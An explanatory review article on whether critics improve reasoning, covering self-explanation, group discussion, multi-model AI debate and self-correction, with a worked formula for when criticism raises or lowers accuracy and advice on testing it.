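# Does a critic improve reasoning? Evidence on explaining, discussing and adversarial checking

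## What a critic is, and what it is compared with

A critic is someone who looks for faults in an answer and in the reasoning behind it. People recommend many forms of criticism, such as explaining your reasoning to a friend, arguing the other side yourself, or having an opponent go over your work. Developers now arrange AI systems in the same ways, with one model checking another's output. Psychologists, education researchers and computer scientists have each tested some of these procedures, but they have worked largely separately and used different measures of success, so results that sound alike often concern different things.

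The solver is the person or AI model that produces an answer and the reasoning for it. The critic looks for faults in that reasoning, and can be the same person or model as the solver or a different one. The judge hears both and decides which answer to accept. Often the judge is not a separate person or model. A student who rereads her own proof is solver, critic and judge at once. Two colleagues discussing a problem criticise each other's reasoning, and each decides whether to change their own mind. Criticism only helps if whoever decides can tell a good objection from a bad one.

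### Two test problems

Many of the experiments use one of two short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the bat-and-ball problem, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the solver has to find the price of the ball. Ten cents comes to mind at once, but the bat would then cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00 and the two together cost 2x + 1.00. Setting that equal to 1.10 gives x = 0.05, so the ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

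Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, included this puzzle in a three-item test of people's readiness to override a first answer. He called the items easy in the sense that people readily understand the solution once someone explains it, and he remarked that catching the error in this one is "tantamount to solving the problem". That makes it an easy test for critics, because saying "check the difference between the two prices" nearly gives the answer. By contrast, a reviewer who spots a flaw in a sales forecast may have no better forecast to offer.

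The other puzzle is the Wason card selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. The solver must name only the cards that need turning over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

Only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule, so the cards to turn are those that could hide that pair. The A could have an odd number on its back, and the 7 could have a vowel. The K can't break the rule because it is a consonant, and the 4 can't because the rule allows any letter behind an even number. The answer is therefore A and 7, and the tempting mistake is A and 4. Groups tend to do much better than individuals on this task. Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford (2024) chose it for *The effect of diversity on group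 decision-making* because most people go wrong on it in the same way, while those who see the answer can explain it fairly easily.

### From explaining alone to a debate before a judge

The procedures form a rough series, in which the critic depends less and less on the solver's own view of the problem. The series starts with self-explanation, in which solvers work alone and tell themselves why each step or claim holds. Bichler, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Worked examples, cognitive aptitudes and the self‐explanation mechanism*, describe it as explanation that learners direct at themselves while they work through the material. *Analyzing Self-Explanations in Mathematics* points out that it need not be aloud, or even in words. The only faults that come up are the ones the solver notices. Someone who thinks the ball costs 10 cents may notice the mistake when trying to say why the bat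 then costs a dollar more, but won't if they explain the answer as "a dollar ten minus a dollar".

A solver can also explain to an imagined listener by writing for a fictitious student or recording a lecture. This takes extra work because the explainer has to consider another person's perspective, as *The Retrieval Practice Hypothesis in Research on Learning by Teaching* notes. But the listener never answers, so every objection still comes from the solver. Kobayashi (2019), in *Interactivity*, sorts kinds of explaining by how much teacher and student interact, from explaining to oneself, through teaching by video or in writing, to teaching face to face. Interaction does not guarantee criticism, since a student taught face to face may just nod and raise no objections.

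A solver who argues against their own answer takes the critic's role and deliberately looks for reasons the answer might be wrong, but still has the same knowledge and blind spots as before. A partner usually brings a separate answer and can question things the solver would have overlooked, unless both have made the same mistake.

The AI counterpart of talking with partners is multi-model discussion. Several models first answer a question separately, then each reads the others' answers and gives a new one. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds, and the majority answer in the last round becomes the group's answer. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes this procedure by its usual name, multi-agent debate. The name is misleading because no model has to defend a side and there is no judge.

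Partners may agree too soon. An appointed opponent must disagree, or check the work again, whatever they privately think. An AI critic can do this for an answer from a person or from another model. Its independence depends on where it comes from. A second copy of the model that wrote the answer has had the same training and may well share the mistake, so a human stranger would be more independent in that case. The series ends with debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides.

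### Demonstrable answers and matters of judgment

How much an objection can settle depends on the problem. A problem has a demonstrable answer if someone who holds the right answer can show that it is right to anyone who understands the problem. Both puzzles have demonstrable answers. Psychologists call such problems intellective tasks. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024), following the psychologist Patrick Laughlin, places them at one end of a continuum. At the other end are evaluative and aesthetic judgments, for which no generally accepted proof exists. Judging whether an essay is good belongs at that end, and choosing between two job candidates mostly does too.

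When the right answer can be proved, a group may adopt it as soon as one member has it, a pattern researchers call "truth wins". The members need some common understanding, which *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* describes as a shared conceptual system. Suppose one member thinks the card rule runs in both directions, so that an even number also requires a vowel. All four cards would then need turning, and that member will not accept the argument for turning only A and 7 until the group agrees on what the rule means.

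*The more the merrier?* (Amir, Amir and colleagues, 2018) calls a problem highly demonstrable when people who failed to solve it are still likely to recognise a correct solution proposed by someone else. A problem can have a single right answer and still not be demonstrable. The study used two puzzles to separate finding an answer from checking it. In one, the solver draws a closed loop through a network of points, visiting each point once, and anyone can check a proposed loop by tracing it. In the other, two players take turns extending a path through the network, and whoever first reaches a dead end loses. The solver has to name a move that guarantees a win. Such a move exists, but checking it means working through every reply the opponent could make, and then every reply to those.

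Amir and colleagues also derive how accurately people must judge answers for larger groups to do better. Let s be the share of people who solve the problem alone, and v the chance that someone who did not solve it still judges a proposed answer correctly. If solvers always judge correctly, a randomly chosen member judges correctly with probability s + v(1 − s). Adding members makes a correct majority more likely only when this probability exceeds one half, which means v > (0.5 − s)/(1 − s). If a fifth of people can solve the problem, v must exceed 0.3/0.8, or 0.375.

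If at least one person can solve the problem, the threshold is below one half, so non-solvers who guess by tossing a coin do not make the group less accurate. Non-solvers can do so only if they do worse than a coin toss, which can happen when a wrong answer is tempting. The people in this model never talk to each other. In the model's terms, a critic who explains well is useful because the explanation raises v.

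### Four outcomes

Researchers who report that a critic helped may have measured accuracy on the current problem, later learning, confidence or persuasiveness. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right at the end of the procedure, and a critic can raise or lower it. The critic's hit rate is the share of wrong answers it objects to, and its false alarm rate is the share of right answers it objects to. Among the answers the critic objects to, the repair rate is the share of wrong ones that the solver replaces with right ones, and the spoiling rate is the share of right ones that the solver gives up.

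The scoring method also affects reported accuracy. Karadzhov and colleagues award a quarter of a point for each card that the solver correctly turns or leaves alone. The tempting choice of A and 4 scores half a point, and someone who then drops the 4 scores three quarters of a point without having solved the puzzle.

Education researchers mostly measure later learning, which is how well students do on a test after studying and explaining the material. Some test immediately and others after a delay, a distinction that *Can prompts improve self-explaining an online video lecture?* draws. For the bat-and-ball problem, a later test might be Frederick's variant, in which a banana and a bagel together cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. (The bagel costs 12 cents.) In many such studies, students explain a correct text or a worked solution, so there is no wrong answer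 to catch, and better test scores cannot show that explaining exposes errors.

A standardised effect size lets researchers compare results from different tests. It is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. Examples are Cohen's d and Hedges' g, which is d with a small correction for small samples. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large, though *Standardized mean differences in meta‐analysis* (Gallardo‐Gómez, Richardson and Dwan, 2024) reports the objection that the importance of a difference depends on its context.

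Confidence is how sure the solver is, and it can rise while accuracy stays the same. A person who has just fluently explained why the ball costs 10 cents has one more reason to believe it. A procedure can also help without changing any answers, if it makes solvers less sure of their wrong ones. *Does increasing social presence enhance the effectiveness of writing explanations?* discusses a version of this called monitoring, which is whether students can tell what they have understood from what they need to study again.

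Persuasiveness is how much an argument changes the minds of the people who hear it. Juries and scientific collaborations rely on a connection between persuasiveness and accuracy. According to *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, they assume that correct answers come with better arguments. The connection is easiest to trust when one side can prove its answer. In matters of judgment, a skilled speaker may win with the worse case, so a judge's change of mind is evidence only that the speaker was persuasive. Checking whether the change was an improvement requires knowing the right answer.

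### What to compare the critic with

Suppose each person has a 30 per cent chance of solving a puzzle alone. The chance that at least one of three people solves it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. If a group always adopts a correct answer when one of its members has it, a group of three will succeed about 66 per cent of the time, even if discussion reveals no fault that its author would have missed. Doing better than one person working alone is therefore a weak standard. *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006) uses a stricter standard by comparing each group with the best of an equal number of people working separately. This is stricter than any alternative available in practice, because only an experimenter with the answer key knows whose answer was best.

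A solver who gets a critic usually also gets a second look at the problem, and any improvement may come from the second look. A comparison at matched effort therefore gives the solver alone the same time, or the same number of model runs, as the solver with a critic. If an answer takes ten minutes to produce and the critic spends another ten on it, the solver alone should get twenty minutes. Experiments on debate before a judge also use a comparison condition called consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer unopposed.

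With AI models, matching effort mostly means counting answers. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, pair each multi-model discussion with a control of the same size. Three models answering in three rounds produce nine answers, so the control is nine independent answers and a majority vote. When one model produces all the independent answers, computer scientists call the method self-consistency, which *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) describes as sampling several chains of reasoning and taking the majority answer. The match is imperfect because models in a discussion also have to reread one another's answers in every round, and therefore need more computation to produce the same nine answers.

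*Debate or Vote* (2025) uses the vote differently, counting the first answers of five models before any discussion starts. This vote takes fewer runs than the discussion. The extra runs may explain the gain when a discussion beats the vote, but a discussion that doesn't beat it has not improved on the models' first answers.

Voting works because independent mistakes tend to cancel. With two possible answers and three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority does worse than a single voter, at about 35 per cent. Averaging numerical estimates also cancels independent mistakes. Karadzhov and colleagues warn that combining judgments reinforces an error that people share. If most people in a crowd wrongly think the ball in the bat-and-ball puzzle costs 10 cents, the majority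 vote will be 10 cents. A majority vote is therefore hard to beat when solvers are usually right, but easy to beat on puzzles built around a tempting mistake. For those puzzles, the best of an equal number of individuals is a tougher comparison.

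## How to work out, and then test, whether a critic helps

A critic leads the solver to correct some wrong answers and to give up some right ones. You can work out whether accuracy rises or falls from five numbers: the solver's accuracy before any criticism (p), the critic's hit rate (h) and false alarm rate (f), and the repair rate (r) and spoiling rate (b) after an objection.

Wrong answers make up a share 1 − p of the total. The critic objects to a share h of them, and the solver replaces a share r of those with right answers, so the gain is (1 − p)hr. Right answers make up a share p. The critic mistakenly objects to a share f of them, and the solver gives up a share b of those, so the loss is pfb. The remaining answers either stay as they were or change from one wrong answer to another, which makes no difference to accuracy. Therefore:

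accuracy after criticism = p + (1 − p)hr − pfb

If a separate judge decides, r and b also depend on the judge, and a poor judge lowers r, raises b, or does both.

### The same critic with two solvers

Suppose a critic objects to 70 per cent of wrong answers (h = 0.7) and 20 per cent of right ones (f = 0.2). After an objection, the solver repairs half of the wrong answers (r = 0.5) and gives up 30 per cent of the right ones (b = 0.3).

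A solver answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right and 400 wrong. A critic objects to 280 of the wrong answers, and the solver corrects 140 of them. The critic also objects to 120 of the right answers, and the solver changes 36 of them to wrong ones. The solver ends with 704 right answers, so accuracy rises from 60 to about 70 per cent.

A solver who is right 95 per cent of the time gives only 50 wrong answers in 1,000. The critic makes 225 objections, 35 to wrong answers and 190 to right ones. The solver repairs 17 or 18 of the wrong answers but gives up 57 of the right ones. Accuracy falls to about 91 per cent, although the critic is as good as before.

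The critic breaks even when (1 − p)hr = pfb, or p = hr/(hr + fb), which here is 0.35/0.41, or about 85 per cent. It helps solvers below that accuracy and harms those above it. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) rearranges the same condition to show how selective a critic has to be. The critic helps only if h/f exceeds pb/((1 − p)r). For the 60 per cent solver the threshold is 0.9, so even a critic who objected at random would do slightly more good than harm. For the 95 per cent solver it is 11.4, and this critic's ratio is only 3.5.

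Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, found that asking models to answer school maths problems a second time can raise or lower their accuracy. Llama 3 8B, a small model, corrected 44.9 per cent of its wrong answers and changed 8.3 per cent of its right ones to wrong ones, so its accuracy rose from 71.0 to 78.1 per cent. GPT-4 Turbo changed only 3.2 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy fell from 93.6 to 92.1 per cent. Because it had started with so many right answers, those changes lowered its accuracy by 3.0 points, while its corrections raised it by only 1.5.

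A more demanding critic isn't necessarily a better one. When Yang and colleagues told Llama to look for problems in its answer, it corrected slightly more of its wrong answers (47.9 per cent) but changed far more of its right answers to wrong ones (22.3 per cent). Those rates lower accuracy from 71.0 per cent to about 69 per cent.

A gain on very hard questions is also a poor guide to results on easier ones. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had models criticise and revise their answers to expert-level multiple-choice questions. DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 13.5 to 20 per cent even though it changed 63 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones, because it had so few right answers to begin with. Some of those were probably lucky guesses. With the same rates of correction and loss, a solver that started at 50 per cent would drop to about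 27 per cent.

The formula also shows what to fix in a critic that isn't helping, provided the hit rate and the repair rate are measured separately. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) used a program to check a model's chemical formulas against a database and supply the right formula whenever it flagged one as wrong. The model got 22 per cent of the formulas wrong. The program caught 82 per cent of those errors, and the model repaired 97 per cent of those caught. Ignoring false alarms, these rates predict a final error rate of 4.5 per cent, and the observed rate was 4 per cent.

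For another property, the energy of forming a material from its elements, the program caught only 19 per cent of errors. Polat and colleagues added a second check that flagged an answer when the model's repeated answers disagreed. The share of errors caught rose to about 94 per cent, but accuracy did not improve. The second check could not supply the right value, so the model often replaced one wrong number with another. For one model, the check also flagged 94 per cent of the right answers.

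Repeating the criticism helps only up to a limit. If the rates stay the same, the 60 per cent solver rises to 70, then 77, then 80 per cent, approaching the break-even point of 85, while the 95 per cent solver falls towards the same point. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives a ceiling of this kind for models that revise their own answers, and its experiments support the assumption of constant rates. That assumption looks doubtful for a human critic, because most of the errors left after one round are ones the critic has already missed.

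### When the critic makes the same mistakes

A critic's hit rate depends on which errors it is measured on. Suppose a critic catches 90 per cent of arithmetic slips but only 10 per cent of errors that come from a misconception the critic shares. On a test where three quarters of the errors are slips and the rest come from shared misconceptions, the hit rate is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent. For a solver who never makes slips but holds the same misconceptions, the same critic's hit rate is 10 per cent.

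If h = 0.1 and the other rates stay the same, then out of 1,000 answers, the solver that starts at 60 per cent accuracy corrects 20 wrong ones but still changes 36 correct ones to wrong. Its accuracy falls to about 58 per cent. The break-even accuracy drops from 85 to about 45 per cent.

| Solver's accuracy alone | After a critic with h = 0.7 | After a critic with h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 58.6% | 40.6% |
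| 60% | 70.4% | 58.4% |
| 80% | 82.2% | 76.2% |
| 95% | 91.1% | 89.6% |

So a critic's average skill matters less than its skill on this solver's mistakes. The second critic may do even worse than the table shows, because a misconception it shares with the solver can also raise its false alarm rate. A critic that believes the ball costs 10 cents will accept that answer and object to the correct one, 5 cents.

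*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula for how much two checkers' errors overlap. If a solver wrongly accepts a share e of a set of false claims and a critic wrongly accepts a share c of the same set, the share that both accept is ec + ρ√(e(1 − e)c(1 − c)), where ρ is the correlation between their errors. How many of the solver's errors the critic catches therefore depends on this correlation as well as on the critic's own error rate. Suppose the solver wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the claims and the critic 10 per cent. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5 per cent, so the critic catches 90 per cent of the solver's errors. If the critic makes every mistake the solver makes, both accept 5 per cent and the critic catches none.

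Gorbett and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.25 for the written verdicts of the 15 models they tested. With that correlation, the critic in the example would miss about 43 per cent of the solver's errors, compared with 10 per cent if the errors were independent. Choosing the two models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 on one measure, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and on another measure it rose slightly.

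In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same one of its three wrong options about 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third for random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, as *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found. The gain from switching to a more capable critic may therefore be smaller on a capable solver's mistakes than it is on average.

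A critic that follows the work too closely can also start to miss its flaws. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an AI system that attempts open mathematical problems. On one problem, a critic that had seen the earlier history accepted incomplete versions of the solution seven times, while a critic that started fresh rejected every one. This evidence comes from a single problem, but starting a fresh critic takes little effort.

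### A test with three arms

Most people don't know h, f, r and b for their own critic and solver, so they have to test the procedure. A good test uses cases with known right answers, such as past decisions with a clear outcome, and compares three arms.

In the first arm, the solver works alone, with effort matched to the other arms. In the second, someone as able as the critic answers the question without seeing the solver's answer, and whoever would normally decide after criticism chooses between the two answers. In the third, the critic reads the solver's answer and objects or doesn't, and the same person decides on the final answer.

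If the critic beats the first arm, it adds something that extra effort does not. If it also beats the second, the objections themselves are useful, beyond the warning that two people disagree. If the second and third arms perform equally well, the tester can choose whichever uses fewer resources.

Polat and colleagues' results show why the second arm belongs in the test. For formation energies, choosing among eight of the model's own answers left 21 per cent wrong, against 24 per cent with the checking program. For chemical formulas the program did better, because a model that has never learned a formula won't produce it in eight attempts either. (The effort was not matched, since the eight answers took about eight times the original computation and the checking program less than twice.)

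AI models can go through all three arms on every case. People can't approach a problem they have already solved as if it were new, so a test with people has to randomly assign different people to each arm.

When too few real mistakes are available, the tester can insert a known error into some correct solutions and leave others unaltered. The share of altered solutions that draw an objection to the planted error estimates h, and the share of unaltered ones that draw any objection estimates f. Without the unaltered solutions, a critic who objects to everything would get a perfect score. The estimates are rough. If a critic finds 35 of 50 planted errors, the observed hit rate is 70 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 81 per cent.

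The planted errors also need to resemble the ones the solver makes. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) argues for collections of flawed solutions in which experts have confirmed that an error is present and what it is. Even a realistic error can be too easy to catch if the solver also acts as the critic. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that most of the language models it tested corrected errors presented as someone else's but not the same errors in their own output. The solver's own past mistakes, left unedited, make better test material.

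Scoring can also create apparent effects. When a program marks a model's answers, it usually counts an answer it cannot read as wrong. If the model then writes the same answer in a readable form, the program records a correction. Chen and colleagues separated these cases from real changes of answer. In tests of two large models, the apparent gain from revision reached 27.5 points, but answers that were readable both times showed no net gain. A tester should count unreadable answers separately.

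The answer key may be wrong too. Polat and colleagues' program at first marked 116 answers about the band gap, a property of materials, as errors, but 107 of those answers were correct. The models had given values measured in experiments, while the key held calculated values, which tend to be lower. Reading a sample of the supposed errors by hand would expose a problem like this.

A tester can find some of the errors that two AI models share without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask both models about pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models label both claims true, they share an error, and the tester doesn't need to know which claim is false. The method misses every case in which both models consistently label the false claim true and the true claim false, so it gives only a minimum for the number of errors they share.

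### Counting corrected and spoiled answers

In the critic's arm, the tester should record the solver's answer before and after criticism and count how many answers were corrected (wrong before, right after) and how many were spoiled (right before, wrong after), because accuracy can stay almost the same even when many answers change. On one set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Stav and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy went from 35.0 to 34.5 per cent after it criticised itself. It had corrected 12.75 per cent of all the answers and spoiled 13.25 per cent, so a better way of deciding which changes to accept could have gained many points.

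Suppose that in 100 cases the solver corrects 12 wrong answers after criticism and changes 5 right answers to wrong ones, so accuracy rises by 7 percentage points. To see whether chance could explain the gain, assume that the critic makes no difference on balance, so each of the 17 changes is equally likely to be for better or worse. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 is then the same as for 17 tosses of a fair coin.

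There are 2¹⁷, or 131,072, equally likely sequences of 17 tosses, and 9,402 of them contain 12 or more heads, a probability of 0.072. Results equally lopsided in the other direction would be just as surprising, so the two-sided probability, or p-value, is twice that, about 0.14. (This p is unrelated to the solver's accuracy.) Researchers usually want a value below 0.05. Statisticians call this calculation an exact McNemar test. It doesn't use the 83 cases that were right both times or wrong both times.

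A p-value of 0.14 leaves open whether the critic helps, because the data fit anything from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 15. If the same proportions hold in 400 cases, with 48 corrected and 20 spoiled, the gain is still 7 points, but the p-value is about 0.0009 and the plausible range is a gain of 3 to 11 points. As a rough check without software, the difference between the two counts should be more than twice the square root of their sum. With 12 corrected and 5 spoiled, the difference is 7, which is below the threshold of 8.2. With 48 and 20, it is 28, which is well above the threshold of 16.5. If the critic's true effect is this large, a test needs roughly 300 cases for an 80% chance of detecting it.

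This count compares the solver's answers before and after criticism, so it can't separate the critic's effect from that of a second look. To separate the two, the tester applies the same arithmetic to the cases that only the critic's arm got right and the cases that only the matched-effort arm got right. This works when both arms use the same solver and the same cases. If each arm has different people, the tester has to compare the arms' overall accuracy, which usually takes more cases.

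The calculation assumes that the cases are separate and that the tester fixed their number in advance. Running one question through a model ten times does not make ten cases. A tester who checks the count every day and stops as soon as the critic is ahead will too often conclude that a critic helps when it doesn't.

### Why impressions cannot replace the test

Someone who uses a critic every day sees its objections but not the four rates. Corrected errors are memorable because someone understood what was wrong, while the loss of a right answer usually goes unnoticed because whoever gave it up now believes it was wrong. The 95 per cent solver in the earlier example would remember correcting 17 or 18 wrong answers but might never learn that 57 of the abandoned answers were right.

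Impressions can also be too pessimistic. Mercier, Trouche and colleagues (2015), in *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, ran six studies in which people tried the Wason card task and then estimated how well others would do on it alone and in discussion groups. Participants included people from the United States, India and Japan, European managers, and psychologists who study reasoning. Every sample underestimated how much discussion helps. Participants did so even after the researchers had explained the right answer, or they had solved the problem in a group themselves.

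According to *Natural born arguers*, a later review of these studies, participants expected discussion to produce only a small improvement, but groups did about five times as well as individuals. Participants also estimated a 50 to 75 per cent chance that someone with the right answer would convince someone with a wrong one, while the real figure is close to 100 per cent. In the formula's terms, they underestimated the repair rate. The psychologists, who all knew the task well, made the same mistake.

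Other experiments on the card task also found large gains. Massolo and colleagues list three comparisons, in which the share of right answers was 9 per cent alone and 70 per cent in groups, 9 and 50 per cent, and 20 and 63 per cent. But the card task has an answer that can be shown to be right, and people who expect little from discussion may be thinking of meetings about matters of judgment.

People who have just worked in a group can instead overrate how well it did. Jourden, a business researcher, found that groups consistently rated their own performance above that of other groups of the same size, except on quite difficult tasks. Groups can't all be better than average, so their ratings are poor evidence of how well they did.

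Confidence is no better a guide. The Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One* describes an experiment in which people made numerical estimates alone or in pairs, and could then revise them after seeing other people's. The pairs were more confident and less willing to take outside advice. Their first estimates were slightly more accurate than individuals' estimates, but this advantage disappeared after everyone had the chance to revise. The pairs would have been significantly more accurate if they had given more weight to the outside estimates.

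## Explaining the reasoning, alone or to a listener

The easiest critic to arrange is the solver, who can explain the reasoning before settling on an answer. Explaining helps with the current problem only if it exposes a fault that the solver would otherwise have missed. A few experiments test whether it does, but many more measure later learning.

### Justifying an answer

In *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training*, Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol (2020) gave 1,748 people four short questions online, each with a tempting wrong answer. One question was what place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second place. The answer is second, though many people say first. The researchers randomly assigned people to seven conditions. One group only answered the questions. Another first wrote four sentences describing an object, in case writing itself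 makes people think harder. A third did the same writing exercise and then justified each answer in a sentence or more.

The people who justified their answers scored higher than the group that did nothing extra (d = 0.47) and the group that only did the writing exercise (d = 0.40). The second comparison is fairer because both groups in it had done the exercise. A fourth group did the exercise and was then told to think for at least 20 seconds about each question. It scored no better than the group that only did the exercise (d = 0.03).

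The experiment doesn't show that explaining helps more than extra time alone, because the people who were supposed to wait took almost no extra time. They spent an average of 91 seconds on the four questions, compared with 250 for the justifiers and 77 for the writing-exercise group. Nothing forced them to wait, and 45 per cent answered at least one question too soon.

Another condition shows that people can improve without spending long on each question. These participants first did a short training exercise on three common reasoning errors. They then did about as well as the justifiers while spending only 82 seconds on the questions, although the training itself took several minutes. Asking trained participants for justifications as well gave no clear further gain.

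*How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* (Isler and Yilmaz, 2022) reports a larger experiment that made people wait. It tested 3,667 people in 18 conditions, using five questions, including the bat-and-ball problem. The table shows some of the results. The times are medians and exclude any training beforehand.

| Condition | Seconds on the five questions | Right answers out of five | Effect size (d) |
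|---|---|---|---|
| Control groups | about 90 | 2.24 | |
| Forced wait, 10 seconds per question | 100 | 2.22 | 0.01 |
| Forced wait, 20 seconds per question | 139 | 2.28 | 0.02 |
| 20 pence for each right answer | 105 | 2.53 | 0.18 |
| Written justification | 389 | 2.55 | 0.19 |
| Short training on reasoning errors | 113 | 2.75 | 0.31 |
| Long training on reasoning errors | 127 | 3.17 | 0.58 |

Justifying answers raised the share of correct ones from 45 to 51 per cent, a much smaller effect than in the earlier study. The questions may explain part of the difference. The earlier ones mostly tested careful reading, and people who have to write a sentence about a question will probably reread it. The bat-and-ball problem also requires setting up the sum correctly, and people can write a fluent justification for the wrong sum.

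In the payment condition, a bonus of 20 pence per right answer raised scores as much as justifying did, and people spent only slightly longer than usual. This makes it harder to argue that explaining has a special power, since some of the benefit of justifying may come from taking the questions seriously. Extra time could also explain the benefit, because even the longer forced wait was much shorter than the time people spent justifying their answers. A test that matched effort would have to keep people thinking about each question for nearly 80 seconds without asking them to write anything.

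One part of the experiment comes closer to using explanation as a critic, because people began with an answer that might be wrong. Isler and Yilmaz asked about 400 people to answer each question within five seconds, then showed them their answer again and had them confirm or revise it. Half only had to wait at least ten seconds first, and the other half also had to write a justification. The average score rose from 1.65 to 2.12 among those who only waited and from 1.69 to 2.22 among those who also wrote a justification.

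The difference between those two gains could easily be due to chance, and neither group did better than people who had answered once at their own pace. People who justified their answers spent about 41 seconds per question on their second answer, compared with 14 seconds for those who simply looked again. This was the most direct test here of whether justifying an answer helps people correct it, and the justifiers did not clearly correct more mistakes, though a small benefit could have gone unnoticed in groups of this size.

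### Explaining is more than thinking aloud

People who talk through a problem often just think aloud, only reporting their thoughts as they occur. *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, a 2011 meta-analysis by the psychologists Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best, pooled the results of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants, who worked either silently or while speaking. Thinking aloud made no difference to how well they did (the correlation was −0.03), but describing or explaining what they were doing improved their performance. Both kinds of speaking tended to slow people down.

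According to Ericsson, thinking aloud only voices thoughts a person already has, while explaining requires reasons they may not have worked out yet. So narrating the subtraction in the bat-and-ball problem is unlikely to expose the mistake, but having to justify the subtraction might.

Education researchers make nearly the same distinction. In *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, Rittle-Johnson, Loehr and Durkin (2017) do not count repeating a text or reporting one's method as self-explanation, because neither adds to what the person has already read or thought. By that standard, much of what people call explaining their reasoning is not self-explanation.

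### What students learn by explaining

Research on learning has found larger effects. In a 2018 meta-analysis of 69 effect sizes, Bisra and colleagues found that students prompted to explain things to themselves did better on later tests, with an average g of 0.55. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a summary for teachers, breaks the results down by the kind of prompt. Prompts to elaborate on a concept had an average effect of 0.87, prompts to explain something 0.68, and prompts to justify something 0.42. Prompts about the learner's own thinking, which are perhaps the closest to criticism, had the smallest average effect, 0.19. That average came from only three results and was not distinguishable from zero.

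The effect also depends on what the other students were doing. It averaged 0.67 when they received no explanation, 0.35 when they read a ready-made explanation, and 0.30 when they used some other study technique. Only five of the results came from experiments that clearly gave both groups equal time, and these averaged 0.41, compared with 0.72 for the 16 in which self-explainers spent longer. With so few equal-time results, the gap could be due to chance. Still, the benefit of explaining over another good use of the same time is probably closer to 0.3 or 0.4 than to 0.55.

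Rittle-Johnson and colleagues pooled experiments on mathematics and separated immediate tests from later ones. On immediate tests, prompts to self-explain improved students' use of the procedures they had practised (0.28), their understanding of concepts (0.33) and their ability to adapt procedures to new kinds of problem (0.46). On tests given a week to a month later, the effects were 0.13, −0.05 and 0.32, and only the last was statistically significant. At most nine experiments included a delayed test.

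Seven experiments took place in classrooms, four of them with computer tutoring systems. They gave weak evidence that explaining improved students' use of procedures (effect size 0.38, p = 0.08) and no evidence that it improved their conceptual understanding. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues suggest that students in a laboratory may try harder to produce a reasonable explanation because an experimenter is watching them.

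Researchers have proposed two main ways self-explanation could help. One is that explaining connects new information with what the learner already knows, which fills gaps and gives the learner several chances to notice a contradiction. The other is that it shifts attention from the surface details of a problem to its structure. For example, when asked to complete 5 + 3 + 7 = 5 + __, many children write 15 because they think the equals sign means "work out the total", while others add up every number and write 20. Explaining why 10 is right and 15 is wrong requires a child to think about what the equals sign means.

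In one of the experiments with such problems, children who explained answers in this way became better at solving equations, including unfamiliar ones. In two later experiments, the researchers first taught children what the equals sign means, and prompting them to explain then had no added benefit. The lesson may already have taught the children the connections that explaining would have helped them make.

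*Is Self-Explanation Worth the Time?* (McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson, 2012) compared children who explained answers with two other groups. One group solved the same problems without explaining, and the other used the extra time to solve more problems. The explainers learned more than the first group, but their advantage over the group with extra practice was smaller and appeared on only some measures. When the researchers asked children why an answer was right or wrong, many described how to get the answer instead.

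Explaining can also take the place of more useful work. In a tax law experiment described by Rittle-Johnson and colleagues, prompting students to explain the principles led them to write more about those principles and do fewer calculations. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* found that worked examples helped students less when paired with prompts to self-explain. A worked example already sets out each step, so a student may gain more by moving on to another problem.

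### Why learning studies say little about catching errors

Students who explain correct material have no errors to find, and when experimenters include wrong answers, they usually label them as wrong. Explaining why a labelled mistake is wrong often helps, but the student doesn't have to find the mistake, which is a critic's main job. Someone checking their own argument doesn't know whether it contains an error, or where.

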